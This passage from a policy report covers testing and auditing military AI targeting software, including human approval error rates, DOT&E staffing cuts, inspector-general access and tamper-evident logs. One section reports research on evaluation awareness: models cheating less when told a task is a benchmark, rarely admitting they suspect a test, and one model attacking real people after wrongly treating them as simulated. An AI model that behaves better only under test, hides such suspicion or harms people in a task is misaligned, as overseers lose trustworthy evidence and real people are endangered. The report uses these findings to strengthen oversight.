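The error rate that matters is the one after the captain's decision. Suppose a captain sees the 293 alerts above, approves 95% of the real targets and rejects 90% of the false ones. About 90 real targets and 20 false ones get through, so 18% of the approved strikes are mistakes. If the captain is tired and rejects only 70% of the false alerts, about 59 get through, and 40% of the approved strikes are mistakes, even though the software performed the same.

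To measure this, testers can plant errors. They might label a grain lorry as a launcher, present an hour-old report as new, or leave a clinic off the list of protected sites, and then count how many captains notice. The errors should come after a long run of correct recommendations, because automation bias builds up over time. Testers should also vary the pace of alerts, from one every ten minutes to one a minute. A second group should run the same missions without the software, because without that comparison nobody can tell whether the software improves on what the headquarters did before.

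DOT&E considers it more critical than ever to measure usability, workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so. That is fair for frustration, but an officer who missed an error can't report it in a survey. Screen recordings and planted errors are better evidence of whether human approval works as a check.

Even in a good test, captains probably perform better than they would in operations, because they know that people are watching and that nobody will die. The share of proposals that they reject in a test is still worth keeping, because a later reviewer can compare it with the share they reject in operations.

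### Connected systems, lost links and deception

Some faults appear only when systems are connected. For example, if one radar's clock runs two seconds behind another's, a drone flying at 180 km/h will seem to be in two places 100 metres apart, and the software may show two drones, even though each radar could pass its own tests. These combinations can be large. DOT&E describes the American missile defence system as having seven weapon systems, a network of sensors and a command-and-control element, all of which have to work together.

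Nobody can assemble all of that for every test, so testers mix real and artificial parts. DOT&E supports the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability, a programme that is building out a test network meant to connect sensors to weapons through realistic command networks, using any combination of live, recorded and simulated data. The brigade could run two real headquarters with recorded radar tracks and simulated drones, change one application, and repeat the mission. Any difference in the results would then come from that application or its connections. Testing every pair this way would take a long time, since the 40 or more applications in NGC2 make at least 780 pairs.

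Testers should also delay, cut and restore communications links at the worst moments. Soldiers notice a complete outage quickly, as some did at Fort Irwin in July 2026, but a slow link is more dangerous because the map still looks live. Suppose the captain approves a strike, sees a bus arrive and cancels, but the cancellation doesn't reach the drone. Testers should record what the drone does and what the captain's screen shows in the meantime. When the link returns, two headquarters may hold different target lists and resend old orders. A sensible pass mark is that the system runs no order twice or after its time limit.

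To test whether the system can be deceived, the department needs an opposing team that does not tell the developers its tricks in advance. The team can use decoys, disguised vehicles, false radio reports or old video replayed as new. The testers should record whether the model was fooled, whether the captain had any chance of noticing, and how many drones the brigade wasted. These tests go out of date when the enemy invents new tricks, so the team has to test again after fielding.

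The opposing team should also attack the network. Courtney recommends making adversarial security tests part of operational testing. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E rated six of 12 systems survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. It also found that cyber testers had not been allowed to test some networks and subsystems. In tests of coordination software, such a restriction could exclude the feed that an enemy would choose to corrupt.

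### Models that recognise a test

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. An agent is software, often built on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. A language model can detect signs that it is in a test and behave differently than it would in a war, whereas a fixed image-recognition model treats a picture the same way in both.

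The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as people intend. Testers can no longer assume that a leading model will mistake a test for real work, though the figure does not show that the model would suspect a test as often in a military headquarters. The technical report behind the finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), warns that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated.

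A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so testers also need to measure whether the suspicion changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. The figure fell to 7% after peralice added one sentence to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

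Hobbhahn (2025) also reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. But the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

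Testers can't rely on a model to tell them when it suspects it is being tested, either. In earlier UK AISI tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

This undermines the 299-mission calculation, which assumes that the software behaves the same way in tests as in use. If an agent behaves better whenever it detects a test, clean test missions show only how it behaves in tests, no matter how many are run.

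An agent in the brigade's software could mistake a real strike for an exercise, which may be worse than mistaking an exercise for a real strike. During a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

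Testers can make a test harder for the agent to recognize by using recorded missions instead of invented ones, and by running the agent in a real headquarters with its outputs disconnected. They can also run each scenario with and without a sentence announcing a test, and include the difference between the results in the test report. The agent may still recognize a test, so it is safer to deny it any permission to send an order to a weapon. The brigade then does not have to rely on how the agent behaves.

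### The Pentagon's independent test office

Congress gave DOT&E its main duties in laws passed in 1983 and 1986. The director advises the defence secretary on operational testing, approves test plans for the programmes the office oversees, and reports on the results to the secretary and Congress. A major weapons programme can't move beyond limited initial production until the director has reported on its operational tests. This gives the office much more influence over missiles and tanks than over software, because once one copy of the software works, the department can install thousands more without a production decision.

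The office's list of programmes under oversight covers those that are very expensive, that attract high interest from Congress or the department, or that provide a critical combat capability. Maven would seem to qualify on several of these grounds. DOT&E's latest annual report, published in March 2026, has chapters on several older kinds of coordination software:

- the Global Command and Control System, which gives joint headquarters a shared picture of operations
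- the Army's Command Post Computing Environment
- the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System and the software of its air operations centres
- the Space Force's command-and-control system.

The office also sent the Senate Appropriations Committee two reports on the Joint Fires Network, which shares targets between the services. The office's annual report for the year to September 2025 has no chapter on Maven or NGC2. This may be partly because the year ended before Maven became a programme of record and before most of NGC2's fielding.

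Across all kinds of weapons, the office judged the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36%) operationally effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. This drop may be due to chance, because even if the underlying rate were still 53%, a group of 11 would contain four or fewer effective systems about one time in five. It is more worrying that the office had too little data to reach a full judgement in ten of the 28 evaluation reports.

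On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or that no law required, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. Authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered to 45 by January 2026:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
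| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Land warfare, which presumably includes Army command systems, lost the most posts and has recovered only one. Cyber assessment is almost back to its old size.

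The argument for the cuts is that the office duplicated work done by others. *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* explained that the services have their own test teams, while the Pentagon office sets policy and oversees major programmes. A second layer of review can slow a programme that releases software every week. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. The office's own annual report describes closer work with the services as a way to remove duplication and inform decisions before they are made.

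The argument against the cuts is that service testers belong to the organisations that want the weapons, while DOT&E was set up to report regardless of competing priorities in procurement. Its remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stopped support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they had less of the secure space needed for classified work. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers called the cuts "costly and reckless" and complained that the department had given no analysis to justify them (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have also asked Hegseth to justify classifying test reports that used to be public, according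 to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

The numbers support the remaining staff's claim that the cuts are harmful, although the staff have an interest in making it. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. The office achieved some of this reduction by merging entries and keeping others under oversight for live-fire testing only. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly four. Duplication is a good reason to merge some reviews, but not to assign programmes to people who lack the expertise to judge them.

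Fast-track purchases are a particular gap in oversight. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, a quick route for prototypes and early fielding. By February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. Coordination software bought through other flexible routes could also escape the office's attention.

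### What Congress has added

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act could give testers a common standard for AI. Each service now decides for itself how many trials are enough, which statistical methods to use and which attacks to test against. Courtney points out that one service's certification of a model carries no presumptive weight with another. The section required the department to form a team from across its organisation by 1 June 2026. The team must write the assessment framework due in June 2027 and set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, although the law does not define that risk. Targeting should clearly get the highest level of assessment.

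The Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office also houses Maven, leads the team, so the people responsible for Maven will also lead the work on how to judge it. The other technology leaders on the team may help, but an independent tester should set the pass marks for Maven. Congress can ask about this when the department briefs the defence committees, which it must do within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the team's creation, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The section excludes systems that the department uses only for research or testing, so a prototype will not be assessed until a unit uses it in operations.

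Section 1534 promotes AI sandboxes, isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without affecting operational systems. It required a task force by 1 April 2026 and a briefing to Congress by 1 August. A sandbox would be a good place to plant errors in the brigade's software and train captains to spot them. It can't reproduce the effects of jammed radios or tired headquarters staff, and a language model might detect that it is being tested. Basumallik and colleagues note that the section does not directly address how a successful experiment should move into real use. For targeting software, that move should include an operational test.

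The 8 December text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has three more sections on testing. Section 212 covers deputy directors of operational testing and the availability of annual reports. The 2025 reorganisation had eliminated the senior deputy posts, and the section therefore addresses one of the changes that GAO examined.

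Section 217 concerns a repository for test and evaluation and regional test hubs, both under the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center. GAO had asked whether the department needed its own repository for digital test data, because DOT&E relies on one that a contractor manages. A shared repository would be especially useful for coordination software if it recorded the model version and test conditions with each result, so that a later team could check whether an old test still applied.

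Section 218 revises the requirement for an alternative test pathway for designated programmes. If the department designates NGC2 or Maven, an auditor should check whether the alternative pathway still includes a test with ordinary soldiers, poor communications and an opponent trying to deceive them.

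## Getting auditors access to a classified system

Test results, legal opinions and error rates for targeting software are often classified, so an auditor needs a legal right to see them. An audit can still stall if a programme's managers are slow to give permission, if there is no secure room, or if nobody on the audit team can read the software's logs.

### Inspectors general and the secretary's veto

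The Defense Department's inspector general can normally start any audit or investigation that seems appropriate. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 408* limits this freedom when the work requires access to information about:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- other parts of the department's ongoing criminal investigations related to national security
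- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

For such work, the inspector general is under the "authority, direction, and control" of the secretary of defense. If the secretary determines that it is necessary to preserve national security interests, the secretary may forbid the inspector general to begin, continue or finish the audit, see the information, or issue a subpoena. An audit of the brigade's software would almost certainly involve both operational plans and intelligence, so the secretary could probably stop it.

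Congress could wait up to 60 days to learn why the secretary stopped an audit. The inspector general has 30 days to notify the armed services committees and the committees that oversee government operations, and the secretary then has another 30 days to give them the reasons. Software with weekly releases would change about eight times in that period. Few secretaries would want to explain in writing why they stopped an audit, so the duty probably still deters casual use of the power. But it doesn't prevent delays lower down. If a programme manager takes four months to answer a request for logs, the 30-day deadlines don't apply because the secretary hasn't used the power.

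The inspector general can also subpoena witnesses outside the government, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. A subpoena could compel an engineer at the company that trained the launcher model to testify. The inspector general has to use other means to get testimony from federal employees.

Some intelligence agencies have their own inspectors general, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition and belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. According to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the NGA Office of Inspector General works under the same 1978 act as the department's inspector general. A separate provision lets the defense secretary stop its audits too, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. Its staff already work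 inside the agency and know its imagery, but their remit doesn't cover the parts of Maven that belong to other offices. A joint evaluation with the department's inspector general is a sensible way around this.

### What GAO can demand

GAO has a broad right to records under 31 U.S.C. § 716. Its head, the comptroller general, may obtain whatever agency records the office needs for its audits, evaluations and investigations. If an agency doesn't produce a record within a "reasonable time", which the law does not define, the comptroller general can write to the agency's head, who has 20 days to answer. GAO can then report the refusal to the president, Congress and others, and after another 20 days it can sue. A lawsuit therefore starts at least 40 days after the letter, and the case itself could take much longer.

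GAO can't sue at all in three situations:

- The record relates to activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.
- Another statute specifically exempts the record.
- The president or the White House budget director certifies that the record falls under the public-records exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. Neither may delegate this decision.

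These exceptions prevent GAO from suing for records, but it keeps its general right to them, so it can still request them and report a refusal to Congress. A separate provision, available on GovInfo, lets the president exempt some sensitive foreign intelligence transactions from audit.

The intelligence exception looks like the most serious one for Maven, because part of the programme sits in an intelligence agency. GAO still got access to that part for its April 2026 study of AI contracts. The agency's cooperation seems to have been enough for a review of contracts, though an agency might be less willing to hand over strike logs.

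GAO can subpoena a private company's records only if a law or an agreement already gives it access to them. A subpoena for the supplier's logs would therefore fail unless the contract for the brigade's software or a law gave GAO access. Fear of leaks is a weak reason to refuse GAO access, because GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency that provided it must, and its staff face the same penalties for unauthorised disclosure as the agency's staff.

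### Committees and special access programmes

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 119*, the department may not start a special access programme until 30 days after notifying the defence committees. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and the appropriations subcommittees on defence. The department must also normally give them 14 days' notice before declassifying information about such a programme and making it public.

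The section also describes two yearly reports. One gives each programme's purpose, milestones, past costs and expected costs. The other justifies each new programme and identifies existing ones with similar technology or missions, which would help to spot two secret offices buying the same targeting model. But according to a note in the Code, the duty to send these reports ended on 31 December 2021. An auditor should ask whether the department still sends them before assuming that the committees have a current list.

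The secretary may leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security. Officials often call a programme with such an exemption a waived programme. The secretary must then give the missing information, with a justification, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Counting the subcommittees, at most 12 legislators receive it. They can ask hard questions, but they are busy, and the section does not entitle them to show a model's error rates to a technical adviser.

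The department also uses "alternative compensatory control measures", extra restrictions that stop short of a special access programme. The law on these measures, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures*, requires similar yearly reports, the same 30-day wait and the same restricted disclosure after a waiver. If waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, the secretary can start the programme at once and notify the committees within 10 days.

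The committees' best protection is also in this law, which bars the secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from any action that limits the defence committees' access to classified programmes they could already see in December 2021, or to later ones within their jurisdiction. The protection covers special access programmes, but the law does not extend it to GAO or the inspectors general.

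The intelligence committees, which oversee agencies such as NGA, have a separate channel. Intelligence agencies call their most restricted programmes controlled access programmes. The Director of National Intelligence must certify whether each one is justified and identify its control officer, according to the statute's text on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. An auditor should ask for that officer's name early, because access requests presumably go to the officer.

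Committee staff also have some direct access to the department's computers. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces § 111* include a 2022 law that requires the department to give these staff access tokens for designated systems. The two systems it names hold reports on major purchases and track the reports owed to Congress. Staff could use these systems to read what a programme office has reported about its software, but not to look up the captain's eight-second approval.

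### From a clearance to a finished report

An inspector general who wants to audit a brigade's software first needs people with clearances at the right level. Since a new clearance can take months, the office will probably choose from staff who already have one, even if someone else knows more about machine learning.

Each restricted programme then has to admit the auditors separately. The auditors explain why they need the information, sign a secrecy agreement and receive a briefing on the programme's rules. This can be slow for coordination software that draws on many restricted feeds. If there are 12 feeds, and each owner independently has a 90% chance of approving the auditors within a month, the chance that all 12 do so is 0.9^12, or 28%. Most such audits would start late or with at least one feed missing. One remedy is for a senior official to approve a single access list for the whole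 audit before it begins.

Refusals at this stage may be hard to recognise. An owner can argue that the auditor doesn't need to know how a sensor works to judge the targeting software. Sometimes that is right, as when the auditor of the launcher model needs the radar's error rate and time stamps but not its design. The owner might also say that the information belongs to an ally or another agency, and pass the request on. The auditors should record each request, its date and the reason for any refusal, so that they can take a pattern of delay to the inspector general and then to Congress.

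Auditors have to work in a secure room where phones are forbidden and the computers connect only to approved networks. These rooms can be scarce, as the Pentagon's own testers found after the 2025 cuts. The software might run only at a headquarters abroad, in which case the auditors have to travel there or have somebody build a copy.

A lack of technical staff also limits audits. An accountant with full access could read the audit log without realising that a changed confidence threshold had doubled the number of alerts. The supplier's engineers can explain the log, but they have an interest in the result. At least one member of the audit team should be able to write and run queries, so that the supplier doesn't choose which examples the team sees.

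An auditor's notes usually carry the same classification as the material they describe, so the auditor can't take them home or email them to a colleague over an ordinary network. If a spreadsheet combines information from two restricted programmes, only people with permission for both may be allowed to see it, which could exclude the auditor's supervisor. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping separate notes for each programme and combining them only where a finding depends on it.

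Finally, officials review the draft for secrets, which is the second point where a long delay is likely. Each owner of a feed may want to read the passages about it. The reviewers should be able to remove classified details but not soften the conclusions, and the auditors should keep a list of the deletions with the reason for each. Under the rules on significant findings from contract audits, inspectors general must mark every redaction in the public version and send the committees an unredacted annex within seven days, according to the text on GovInfo. The same rule would work well for AI evaluations.

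### What the public knows about the 2026 Maven evaluation

The inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA jointly evaluated how NGA had integrated Maven. The public listing for the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* gives the title, the department under review and the report number, DODIG-2026-055. It shows no questioned costs and one recommendation, which is still open and is not marked as significant. The listing has the words "Report is Classified" in place of the recommendation's text.

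The NGA Office of Inspector General, the other partner in the evaluation, gave more detail in an unclassified summary in its half-yearly report to Congress. The two offices issued the evaluation on 10 February 2026. They assessed how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its own imagery work and supplied it to the rest of the department. They found significant progress on both, in line with department policy, and reported that NGA's analysts and the combatant commands had begun using it operationally.

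The evaluators also found that NGA had no formal process for prioritising, standardising and sustaining Maven's present and future AI capabilities. Their only recommendation was that NGA write one, with milestones, a plan for upkeep, and a procedure for submitting and ranking requests for new capabilities, although the summary describes this gap as outside the scope of the evaluation. The 2022 evaluation of Maven's contracts also found good work that nobody had turned into a formal process.

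The Pentagon's listing thus withholds a recommendation whose substance NGA's inspector general has published. The classified version may well contain details that should stay secret, such as the names of capabilities, but the listing could have included NGA's one-sentence version without apparent harm.

The summary gives no figures to support "significant progress", and it doesn't mention how often the models misidentify objects, which records the evaluators examined, or whether anybody delayed or refused access. Even the full report may not contain the error rates, because the evaluation's stated objective concerned integration and fielding. NGA took over Maven's imagery work in December 2022 and the Chief Digital and AI Office took the rest, so the evaluation can't be read as a verdict on all of Maven and may contain little about the part that ranks weapons for a strike.

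It is also unclear who will close the recommendation. Four weeks after the evaluation, Feinberg ordered the transition that removed responsibility for Maven's cyber risk from NGA. If other duties move too, the new owner could argue that the recommendation was meant for someone else.

### Ways to report a secret finding

| Method | Who learns what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classified report with a public summary | Cleared officials and committees get the findings; the public gets the gist | The agency under review has a say in what the summary may include |
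| Public count of recommendations | The public learns that something remains unfinished | One recommendation could concern paperwork or a dangerous fault |
| Closed briefing | Legislators and cleared staff can question the auditors | It leaves little for anyone to check later, and legislators can't discuss the details in public |
| Cleared outside experts | Auditors or committees get an independent technical opinion | Few people have both the skill and the clearance, and some have worked for suppliers |

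The methods work best together, and the public summary deserves the most effort because it is the only one that gives outsiders anything to judge. Suppose an audit finds that four in five of the launcher model's alerts are false. The classified report would give the rates for each type of terrain and vehicle. The public summary could report only that most alerts were false, that officers had too little time to check them, and that the programme office had agreed to fix this by June. Even that might lead an enemy to put out more decoys, which is a reason to delay the summary until after the fix, but not to drop it.

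Outside experts already carry out financial audits. NGA's inspector general hired an independent accounting firm to examine the agency's 2025 financial statements. The firm declined to give an opinion because it could not get enough evidence, and that conclusion is public even though much of NGA's work is secret. An outside team that examined a targeting model could likewise publish a one-line result: adequate, inadequate, or unable to tell. If a headquarters was already using the model, "unable to tell" would be an important finding.

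### Over-classification and the October 2026 pilot

Some details of targeting software need protection. But officials tend to classify too much, because they are likely to get into more trouble for wrongly releasing a secret than for classifying something harmless. For each unnecessary classification, auditors have to request another permission and leave more out of the public summary.

The Pentagon itself acknowledges problems with how it classifies information. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools for classification on 5 October 2026. In his memo, Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications, data trapped in separate systems and eroded public trust. An earlier Air Force notice described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about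 140 million paper pages.

The pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the Air Force developed, and is due to start on a small scale within six months. If it succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which designated officials have made until now. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Lawrence's questions about which AI models it would use.

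Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought automation could help with misclassified and isolated information. But he warned that it could also make mistakes faster, that allies with weaker security might receive secrets by accident, and that an enemy could piece together a secret from several individually harmless releases. Even a 1% error rate would be serious at this scale, because ACME would get 1.4 million pages wrong if it handled the whole paper backlog.

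A single digital reference would clearly help auditors if it recorded who classified something, when and why. They could challenge a label in minutes instead of searching for the right official. But if engineers train the tool on past decisions that were often too strict, it may reproduce them and still score well on a test that treats those decisions as correct. The test set should contain documents that independent reviewers have reclassified from scratch, and a named official should still be accountable for each disputed label.

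### The independence of inspectors general

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, Robert Storch, according to Shane (2025), in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*. The two-sentence dismissal emails cited "changing priorities," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The White House called the officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" who had turned the justice system against their political enemies. In court, government lawyers argued that limits on the president's power to remove inspectors general were unconstitutional.

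The administration's constitutional argument is more serious than its description of the officials. Inspectors general are part of the executive branch, which the president leads, and a watchdog whom nobody could remove would be hard to hold accountable. But the law allowed the president to remove them if he gave Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each case, and he did neither. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the dismissals had broken the law, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). She refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. Mark Greenblatt, a dismissed inspector general who had not joined the lawsuit, responded that "independence is essential to effective oversight".

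Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. In June 2026 the court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The ruling probably weakens the dismissed officials' position, although their dispute is about notice and reasons rather than whether the president may remove them. Their case was still listed as open in July.

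Oversight seems to have declined since then. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) reports that the inspectors general of cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the six months to March 2026 than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. Two government shutdowns in those six months may explain part of the drop. The figures cover all the departments together, so they don't show what happened to defence audits. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the administration also put a hold on funding for the inspectors general's joint council in 2025. NGA's evaluators work to that council's quality standards.

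Complaints from insiders matter more when a system is secret, because outsiders can't see its faults. The law forbids reprisals against employees, including members of the armed forces, who take a complaint to an inspector general, unless they knew it was false or disregarded whether it was true. A captain who reported that nobody in the headquarters checked the alerts should have protection. But good-government groups and lawmakers of both parties warned that moves by Hegseth and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, would discourage whistleblowers, according to Newhouse (2025), in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*.

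The best evidence that the office is still useful is a September 2026 report on the war with Iran by Storch's successor, Platte Moring, and two other inspectors general. Trump had nominated Moring and Hegseth had endorsed him, but the report contradicted the administration. It disclosed hundreds of damaged or destroyed buildings at American bases and "strategic inventory shortfalls" of munitions, which Hegseth had denied. In *Inspectors General Live!*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith (2026) explains that this was possible because Congress requires a quarterly report on any overseas operation of this kind that lasts more than 60 days. He also notes that Hegseth knew of the report well in advance. Hegseth might have tried to use the veto in section 408, but it is debatable whether it applied, and he would have had to report using it to Congress.

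In 2019 Trump told the acting defence secretary to stop similar reports on other wars. The acting inspector general, Glenn Fine, answered that the law required them and kept publishing. A duty to report on a fixed schedule seems to protect an inspector general better than the freedom to choose what to investigate, because a missing report has to be explained. The quarterly reports cover operations, not software, but US forces used Maven in the war with Iran, so Moring's next report could reasonably include a few unclassified paragraphs on how well Maven worked.

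## Keeping records that an auditor can check

Even an auditor with every clearance can't examine a decision that nobody recorded. Suppose an auditor asks, a month after the strike beside the village, why the captain approved it in eight seconds. By then the software has probably changed several times and the captain may not remember that truck, so the answer has to come from the audit log.

### What to record

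| Record | What an auditor can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with the time of each observation and of its arrival | Whether the software relied on the patrol's forty-minute-old report, and which feeds were down |
| Model and software versions | Whether this was the version that testers and lawyers had examined |
| Settings, such as the alert threshold and the list of protected sites | Whether someone had lowered the threshold or forgotten to load the clinic |
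| Output, confidence score and the options ranked lower | Whether the error lay in the label "launcher" or in the choice of drone |
| The screen as the captain saw it | Whether the age of the patrol's report was visible or took another click |
| Who approved or changed the recommendation, and in what role | Whether that person had the authority, and whether a program made the change instead |
| When the recommendation appeared and when the captain decided | The longest time the captain can have spent on that screen |
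| The order sent, and the drone's acknowledgement | Whether the drone received the order that the captain had approved |

Some of these records need careful interpretation. The eight seconds are damning if the captain first saw the truck on that screen, but less so if the captain had already been watching it on live video for ten minutes. The log also has to include the recommendations that officers rejected, because auditors need them to calculate the headquarters' rejection rate.

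Most of this takes up little space, but video takes up a lot. If the brigade's six drones each send five megabits per second around the clock, they produce about 324 gigabytes a day. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full video for a few minutes around each recommendation, plus a random sample of the rest so that reviewers can look for launchers the model missed.

The U.S. Army's *Business System Application Layer Audit Log Policy* (2025) already provides a detailed list of this kind for finance, contracting, logistics and personnel systems. System owners must log events such as logons, searches, deletions, exports and permission changes wherever an application has them. Each entry needs a unique number, a time to the millisecond, the application's version, and the identity of the person or program that acted. All of this would be useful in the brigade's software, but the policy doesn't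 cover command systems. It also has no field for a confidence score or the contents of the screen, because it wasn't written for software that recommends strikes.

Command systems must meet general security controls, which include logging. However, a log designed to catch intruders may record that the captain opened a page but not what was on it. The Senate has proposed a separate record-keeping duty.

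The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September, requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets that they use "to generate or test software". Read literally, this covers a model that helped to write the code but perhaps not the one that labels trucks. However, the instruction lists the traceability of "AI-driven components" as a purpose, which suggests a wider reading, so a programme office should record both kinds of model. The instruction also requires the department's organisations to keep managing a program's records after they retire it, which matters because auditors often start late.

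### A log that exposes tampering

Someone who controls a computer can usually edit its log. After a bad strike, an officer or a supplier's engineer might change the eight seconds to 45. A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect such a change but doesn't prevent it.

The log relies on a digest, a short number that a fixed formula calculates from any amount of data. The same data always produce the same digest, and even a tiny change almost always produces a different one. Each log entry contains the digest of the entry before it, so the latest digest depends on every entry in the log. The headquarters regularly sends only the latest digest to an outside body, such as the inspector general.

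A reader can check a toy version on a calculator. We write each entry as a number, add the previous digest, square the sum, and keep the remainder after dividing by 9,973 as the new digest. The first entry has no previous digest, so we add 0.

| Entry | As a number | Calculation before dividing | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags truck 14 with a score of 90 | 1490 | (0 + 1490)² = 2,220,100 | 6094 |
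| Captain approves (code 1) after 08 seconds | 108 | (6094 + 108)² = 38,464,804 | 8916 |
| Software sends drone 3 to truck 14 | 314 | (8916 + 314)² = 85,192,900 | 3534 |

The inspector general receives only the number 3534. Later, somebody changes the captain's time to 45 seconds, so the second entry becomes 145 and its digest becomes 502, which no longer matches the 8916 stored in the third entry. A careful forger would also recalculate the third digest to make the log consistent again, but the new final digest would be 7638, which doesn't match the inspector general's 3534.

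The toy formula has only 9,973 possible digests, so a forger could soon find a false entry with the same digest as the original. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible digests. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

The digest should also keep the log's contents secret from the inspector general's office. But log entries are often short and predictable, so somebody with the digests could guess an entry and check it against its digest. The headquarters can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before calculating its digest, and keeping those numbers with the classified log.

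If the headquarters sends the digest only at midnight, a forger has the rest of the day to rewrite the record of a morning strike. It would be better to send it hourly. A headquarters that has lost its links can't send anything, so auditors should look closely at entries made while the links were down.

Even a perfect chain can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. For example, the log will preserve the error if the model misidentified a grain trailer as a launcher, and it will list the captain as the user if a lieutenant used the captain's account.

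The chain also can't prove that the log is complete. If the software never recorded an order, there is no deleted entry to detect. The best check is a record that somebody else keeps. Suppose that record shows the brigade left with 12 drones and returned with nine, but the log has only two strike orders. The auditor would have to find out whether the third missing drone crashed or somebody used it without a logged order.

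The department's September instruction already requires a similar technique for software, a "cryptographically verifiable chain of custody" for programs and their components. An auditor could use this to check that a headquarters was running the program the department had approved, and the log's own chain would protect the record of how people used the program.

### Rerunning the decision

With good records, an auditor can replay a recommendation by loading the old software version and settings, feeding in the stored inputs and comparing the result with the log. If the software again labels the truck a launcher with a score of 0.9, the log is probably accurate. The auditor can then change one input at a time. If removing the patrol's old report takes the truck off the captain's list, the truck's place on the list depended on that report.

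A matching replay doesn't show that the recommendation was right, because a faulty model will usually repeat its mistake. Getting a match can also be hard.

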